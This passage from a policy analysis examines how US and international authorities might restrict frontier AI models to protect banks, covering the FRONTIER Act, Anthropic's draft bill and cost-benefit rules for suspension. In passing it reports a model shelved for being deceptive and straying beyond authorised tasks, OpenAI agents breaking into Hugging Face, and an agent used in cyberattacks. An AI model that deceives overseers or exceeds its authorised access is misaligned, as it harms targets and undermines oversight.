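Supporters reply that they also want federal supervision. Lawfare points out that every major frontier laboratory except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and Congress could add all three. Hassabis argues that a body without substantial industry money could not hire the best experts or pay for large-scale tests. His board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and developers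 below the frontier would be exempt.

These replies address much of Steele's concern about the final design, but they address the voluntary stage less well. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If five developers funded an AI body equally, a developer that left after a bad result would cut the body's budget by a fifth.

A private body might also be unable to suspend a model by itself. The Cato Institute says that writing rules, inspecting companies, judging disputes and imposing penalties raise different constitutional problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI body could test models and report the results, but a government official might have to confirm any order to take one off the market.

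### How much financial regulators know about AI

New York has put its AI office inside a financial regulator, and the Treasury's original plan would have done something similar nationally. Banks would benefit from a regulator that understood their payment systems, but few financial authorities know much about AI.

Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that covered 130 central banks and financial authorities, 350 financial firms and more than 140 AI suppliers. Firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, and only two in ten authorities reported advanced use. 24% of authorities collected data on how the industry used AI, and 43% had no plans to start collecting it within two years.

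The missing data is more worrying than the adoption figures, because a supervisor does not need to use AI heavily to oversee it well. In the same survey, 76% of industry respondents relied on OpenAI. An authority that collects no data could not tell which of its banks rely on OpenAI, or what would stop working if OpenAI withdrew a model. The survey ended in January 2026, before Mythos alarmed central banks, and some authorities have probably started collecting data since.

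The gap in expertise may also be harder to close than in finance. INSEAD Knowledge argues that financial regulators at least understand the kinds of risk their industry faces, whereas AI has many risks nobody has identified. The SEC would have to judge tests for biological weapons, a subject unrelated to its work.

A narrower role would be more sensible for financial regulators. Another authority could decide whether to restrict a model, while bank supervisors would have a legal right to see the authority's findings, request tests on software that banks share, and ask for a delay while banks make repairs.

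### An agency that answers to the president

A dedicated AI agency could hire specialists and cover every kind of danger. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency exists, and Senator John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that the president would control both bodies, because every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June.

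The SEC is no exception, so putting an AI body under it would do little to protect developers from a president who wanted to punish one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon before the June suspension shows why developers might worry, whatever the government's motives were. The Federal Reserve is better protected, but if it had power over the country's most valuable AI companies, presidents would have another reason to try to control it.

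Gadinis would instead model AI oversight on accounting. Accountants' professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973. A 2001 reform replaced it with a board independent of the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who had left their firms. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. A similar board for AI would write the safety requirements, and independent auditors would check that developers met them.

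The plan would make it harder for either developers or politicians to control the standards, but it leaves open who would stop a dangerous model. Accounting also shows that good standards are not enough. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the power to the Commerce Department. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

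The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer uses it only internally. As in New York's law, the threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could act without either in an emergency. The developer could then ask for a hearing inside the department, which would have to produce its evidence and rule within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

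If this law had applied in June, the government would have had to give Anthropic written reasons and the conditions for restoring its models. But Anthropic might never have had a court hearing, because, except for constitutional claims, courts could review a provisional order only after a final order had followed it. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it without a final order.

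The bill would also prohibit any official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different reason from imminent catastrophic risk.

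The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is better for banks than those in the California and New York laws. It includes help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available, even if people direct the attack, so it would cover a criminal gang using Heron to break into a payments program. However, the bill measures economic harm by property damaged or lost. A week without payments could threaten the whole financial system, but lawyers might dispute whether it had destroyed $1 billion of property.

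A more basic weakness of the bill is its threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so the Secretary could not use the emergency power against them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, and predicts that the office running the system will be "unprepared" and "underpowered".

### Anthropic's draft

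Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, based on ideas in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill's harm thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act.

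| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the department's request |
| Length of first order | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Role of judges | Overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decide every question afresh |
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |

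*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) is the source for the compute threshold and the length of the order. It also reports that the draft has a revenue test of $500 million. Anthropic's version is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, at least on compute.

Safety advocates objected mainly to the role of the court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that judges would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This may matter less than Calvin suggests, because the department would already have to prove an imminent catastrophe. The burden of proof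 is the greater obstacle, since a judge with no technical training would have to decide within days whether a flaw in a model's safeguards was serious.

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. A better compromise might let the Secretary's order take effect immediately but require a court to review it within about a week. That would have given Anthropic a hearing in June without leaving a dangerous model available in the meantime.

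The second dispute is about evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Evaluators would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access, as METR does at Anthropic. The evaluator would report at least every six months and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. It could lose its licence if it approved safeguards that proved inadequate. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this approach because it draws on private expertise that the government lacks.

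Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that they would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The experience of credit rating agencies makes this plausible, but the SEC had officially recognised those agencies long before 2008, so a licence helps only if the government is willing to revoke it. With very few qualified evaluators, revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody to assess it. The FRONTIER Act would also protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which makes the threat of losing the licence more important.

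Both bills would override state laws on reporting, audits and incidents at frontier developers. Hashim says Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. If federal rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

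In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may ask for a bill that falls short of its ideal. But offering this draft as a starting point as late as September suggests to Mowshowitz that Anthropic would settle for an unacceptable compromise.

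### Rules that suit the largest companies

An industry can capture a future regulator by shaping the law that creates it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents the laws that passed as building blocks for a national system. This pattern is consistent with capture, but legislators might also have copied existing practice because they knew companies could follow it. The industry has not welcomed every rule, either. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the audits in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act.

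Rules can also protect large companies by burdening small ones. The FRONTIER Act limits this by requiring licensed evaluators only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A middle tier, with lighter audits, starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. If audits cost $5 million over those three years, they would take 0.1% of revenue from the smallest company in the top tier and 10% from the smallest in the middle tier. The middle-tier company would still have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so it could probably afford the audits.

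These limits weaken safety because a small team that built a powerful model cheaply would escape both kinds of audit. The Secretary could still suspend the model if its training had exceeded the compute threshold.

### Can developers restrain themselves?

Developers already hold back some models without a legal order. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

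This is evidence that a company will give up a planned product for safety reasons. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have decided differently. The decision also came two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when it had strong reasons to look careful. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay may have done it little harm. It would be a harder test if a rival were about to release a similar model and OpenAI had no replacement ready.

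The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were also not designed to protect banks. A model that obeyed its users perfectly and was excellent at breaking into payment systems might have passed them.

Company structures have not been a reliable check either. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, with most of the board replaced. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now want developers to agree on shared limits, which suggests they doubt one company can hold back for long alone. Rivals that agreed to slow down together might face antitrust claims, so even a voluntary slowdown could need a public authority to arrange it.

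### Agreement between countries

No American authority could stop people abroad from running a foreign model. Hassabis's tests would cover Chinese and open-weight models, but failing them would only keep a model off the US market, and a criminal could still download it elsewhere.

Opponents of regulation also fear that reviews would help China catch up. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. Claims Journal reports that David Sacks criticised America for "tying itself in knots", partly over government approval of models. The objection is much stronger against long delays than against Hassabis's review. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, as the Bank of England's evidence indicates, a 30-day review would take up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Developers could also keep training their next model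 during the review.

Belfield proposed a stronger international system in 2024. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country regulated frontier AI properly. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for controlled nuclear goods.

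The plan assumes that developers will keep needing far more computing power. Belfield concedes that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the plan, and such improvements have since come quickly. Chips still matter for research and for running models, but denying a country the newest ones might not stop it from building a dangerous model. The nuclear system also took decades to build.

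Shared standards could spread faster than a treaty. Gadinis notes that more than 140 jurisdictions now require the international accounting standards, although the United States never adopted them. A bank supervisor in Paris could use test results from an American laboratory if both countries accepted the same tests, but each government would still need its own power to act on the results.

Britain hopes to agree on broader principles first. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

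The G20 is a useful forum for financial authorities because its members include both the United States and China, and because Bailey asked them in August for safe release of models. Disclosure and independent checks could also give bank supervisors earlier warning of dangerous capabilities. But the compact's four subjects do not include a power to restrict models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. If the negotiations last throughout Britain's presidency, the UK may not have its own law on restricting frontier models before 2028.

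## Would restricting a powerful model make the financial system safer?

Restricting a frontier model could make banks less safe, even if an authority has a clear power to do it. A model that helps a criminal find a flaw in a payments program also helps the bank's security team find it first, so the effect of a restriction depends on whether it hinders the criminal or the security team more.

### What a restriction can prevent

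The strongest argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses it to break in. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the attacker will finish first unless the defender has some other advantage. They cite an average of about 63 days to fix a known flaw in the software sector, which means defenders could complete many repairs if attackers had to wait even two or three months for a new model.

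Restricting a model could also reduce the number of capable attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that a shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that frontier AI is removing that limit. They describe a 2025 campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, some of them in finance. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The group broke into only a few targets and had to check the agent's findings because some were made up, but newer models are much more capable. Without such a model, many ordinary criminals could not carry out attacks like these, though a government's hackers might.

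Some of the harm is also permanent. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and a bank may never recover stolen money or destroyed records. An authority that suspends a model by mistake, however, can restore it a week later. This difference is a reason to act on incomplete evidence, provided that a mistaken suspension does little damage.

### Defenders lose the same tool

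Suspending a model by mistake does harm if it stops banks and their suppliers from finding their own flaws. Landolt and colleagues studied this problem with a game in which a developer can release a model to everyone, to defenders first or to nobody. Five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the chance that attackers and defenders would complete each step in a given week. They put an attacker's chance of finding a particular flaw with Claude Mythos Preview at 31%, and the chance of then writing an exploit for it at 26%. With the older Opus 4.6, their estimates were 22% and 14%.

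The average wait for each step is one divided by its weekly chance, so

expected weeks = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + …

An attacker with Mythos Preview needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender with the same model needs about 10.2 weeks to find the flaw, write and test a patch, and ship it. The same calculation for each release policy gives:

| Who gets Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | Who is ahead |
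|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Withholding the model from everyone halves the attacker's lead. The defender gets ahead only by having the model first. The full game also includes the weeks users take to install a patch and assumes that attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. In that version, the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders a head start of about 168 days, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release.

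These results depend on a language model's guesses about other language models. When Landolt and colleagues varied the guesses, a head start for defenders was still the best choice in 95% of runs for Mythos Preview. In the game, however, there are at most three flaws, every defender gets the model at once, and attackers have no rival model to switch to.

Evidence from real software supports part of the argument. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 firms that had early access through Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds rose about two and a half times, and suppliers fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The increase was only about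 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, including five banks, but that comparison ends in May, before the largest rises.

It is less clear that early access reduced attacks. Of the flaws the firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. The share exploited fell after the launch, but mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers didn't use. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. A benefit might appear later, since attackers had probably developed many of this year's exploits before the launch.

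An authority can avoid much of the loss by exempting defenders, as the US government partly did two weeks into the June suspension. Defenders can also switch models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the July attack by OpenAI's agents, though this took considerable effort.

### Firms stop in the middle of their work

Suspension also harms firms that use the model for things other than security. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their operations stopped mid-task in June. A bank that used a suspended model to detect fraud would have to find a replacement or let more fraud through.

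The disruption from a restriction depends heavily on timing. Delaying a model before release, as with OpenAI's Sol, causes little disruption, but restricting it a year later could interrupt work at hundreds of banks. An authority can reduce the disruption by giving notice or letting existing uses continue for a while, unless those uses are themselves the danger.

Repeated suspensions could do more lasting harm. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, which helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Foreign banks that fear losing an American model could switch to an open-weight one, which is easier than building a satellite system. They would then be safe from sudden suspension, but any later restriction would reach fewer users. Published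 criteria and guaranteed access for allies' banks would weaken the incentive to switch, although Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with Washington.

### Attackers switch to another model

Restricting one model achieves little if an attacker can download another that is just as good. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

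Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, was still well behind the top US models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could turn known flaws into complete exploits. It scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The most serious result was running arbitrary code on the target, which Kimi K3 achieved in none of the 41 tasks and the best closed models achieved in about 20.

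Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, which the US government had suspended in June. On a simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too few attempts to show which is better. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) put the cost of each successful attack at about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not have to remove its safeguards.

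A permanent ban on Mythos 5 in June would therefore have delayed public access to a model of its ability by about five months. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the simulated networks, but the results still show how quickly a restriction on one company's model can become ineffective.

Five months could still be very useful. It is close to the 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues recommend, although the two figures come from unrelated methods and the match may be a coincidence. Two newer OpenAI models have solved AISI's hardest test, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Restricting the newest models would therefore still deny attackers a capability they cannot get from models they can download. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

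An authority can reasonably base the length of a restriction on the gap between closed and open-weight models. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, withholding the closed one blocks few attackers and still denies defenders a tool. An authority could therefore make each order expire after a few months unless new tests show that the restricted model is still ahead of open-weight models.

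Longer-lasting controls on software have a poor record. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but people spread the methods through academic papers and free software. The government had largely given up the controls by 2000. Open-weight models are just as easy to copy, though running the largest ones takes far more computing power than encrypting a message.

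### Nagel's case for wide access

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argued for wide access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting it to selected organisations. At an event in Rome, he called the model a "double-edged sword" that could strengthen security or expose its weaknesses. He said "all relevant institutions" should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to the security news site teiss.

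Glasswing's twelve launch partners were all headquartered in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. A German bank could reasonably complain that an American company had given a rival better protection. Nagel's stated concern was competition, but unequal access could also make small banks' customers more likely to move their deposits to large banks during a wave of attacks, as in the ESRB's mildest scenario.

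Banks without access to the model still benefit when Microsoft or Google repairs a flaw and they install the update. Mosk also found that outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, shifted their attention to other suppliers' software after the launch. A researcher who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in software from other suppliers outside China. Part of the fall may have begun before the launch. Neither benefit extends to software that a bank wrote for itself, which only the bank or someone it trusts can inspect.

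The argument against Nagel's position is that wider access gives thieves more chances. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance a year of losing control of its access. With 13 organisations, the chance of at least one loss a year is about 12%. Glasswing's expansion in June added roughly 150 more, which would raise the chance to about 81%. The real risk per organisation is unknown, but some of the attackers in autumn 2026 used illegally resold access to commercial models.

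Access is also of limited use to a bank that cannot fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Even some of the world's best security teams may have found more flaws than they could handle.

Nagel seems right about the banks and clearing systems, wherever they are based, whose failure would hurt everyone else. For smaller banks, a trusted service could run the model and send them the results. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) suggests keeping agents that can attack systems inside audited, isolated environments and using them to train purely defensive agents for wider release. But an agent that is good at finding flaws may need little extra help to exploit them.

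### A simple rule for suspension

A simple rule brings these costs and benefits together. An authority should suspend a model if

blocked share × potential attack losses > defensive value lost + cost of disruption

The blocked share is the proportion of losses that the suspension would prevent, after some attackers have switched to other models. Suppose that attacks using the model would cause losses of 100, in any unit, and that suspending it would cause losses of 20 to defenders and 5 from disruption. The suspension would then break even if it blocked 25% of the attack losses. If it blocked 30%, it would prevent losses of 30 and be just worthwhile, but if it blocked only 10%, it would do more harm than good.

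Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but an authority can use the rule to work out what it should try to learn. The most useful fact is often whether other models can do the same thing. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, the blocked share in June was probably small. Good substitutes also reduce the defensive value lost, since defenders can switch too. They reduce disruption much less, because a bank still has to test and install the replacement.

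An average also doesn't show how severe the worst loss could be. Potential losses of 100 might mean a steady stream of thefts, or a 1% chance of losing 10,000 when payments stop across a country. Banks can absorb the thefts, so a financial authority could reasonably give the second case more weight and suspend a model even when the blocked share is below 25%. But it would have to treat both sides of the rule the same way, because taking a tool away from defenders might make the same disaster more likely.

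### Staged release and tiered access

In a staged release, trusted defenders get the model first and the public gets it later. Suppose that, compared with suspension, this reduces the defensive value lost from 20 to 4 and the disruption from 5 to 1, but stolen access lowers the blocked share from 30% to 25%. The net benefit is 25 − (4 + 1) = 20, compared with 30 − (20 + 5) = 5 for suspension. Staged release can therefore be better even though it stops fewer attacks. It works best when defenders can remove the danger in a few months, as they can with most software flaws.

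Tiered access lasts longer because it limits who may use a model according to how dangerous the model is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers. Anyone could download models made for learning. Researchers and businesses could use more capable models, with identity checks and record-keeping that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through controlled access that the provider could withdraw.

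Toh and Jain would judge a model on its capability, its autonomy, the area where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest tier that any of these four indicates would apply:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, area of use, purpose and safety)

Some proponents of restriction want an independent body to decide whether to restrict a model, because developers cannot credibly check themselves and legislators are slow. They accept that weights will leak, that some foreign developers will publish anyway, and that restricting frontier models concentrates power.

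Toh and Jain count financial market operations as a high-consequence area, so even a small trading model would belong in the scheme's top tier. That tier would then include simple algorithms that can learn to collude, which a capability threshold would miss. But a fund can write such an algorithm itself, and limits on who may obtain frontier models would not prevent this.

Developers can also restrict one ability and leave the rest of the model available. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Some legitimate researchers will lose a tool, but banks can still use Claude to repair their software. A lasting limit suits this danger better than a staged release because many banks will need more than a few months to replace their encryption.

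| Danger | Most suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many flaws in software that banks share | Staged release | Defenders can repair most of them within months |
| Breaking widely used encryption | Tiered access, or a block on that ability | Replacement takes longer than a staged release would last |
| An attack under way through one developer's service | Short suspension | Attackers need time to move to another model |
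| Publication of dangerous open weights | Delay before release | No later order can recall them |
| Many banks' agents making the same mistake | Rules on how banks use AI | The users are trusted firms |

Suspension is useful in fewer situations than the other measures, but in an emergency it might be the only one that works fast enough. If criminals were using a hosted model to empty bank accounts and the developer could not tell which users were responsible, a two-day suspension could give banks time to block the attack. The suspension would help much less if the criminals had an open-weight model ready as a backup.

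The limits on access would do little about mistakes that banks' own agents have in common. The banks could all pass the identity checks, qualify for the highest tier and use the model for its approved purpose, and their agents could still all sell the same shares on the same morning.
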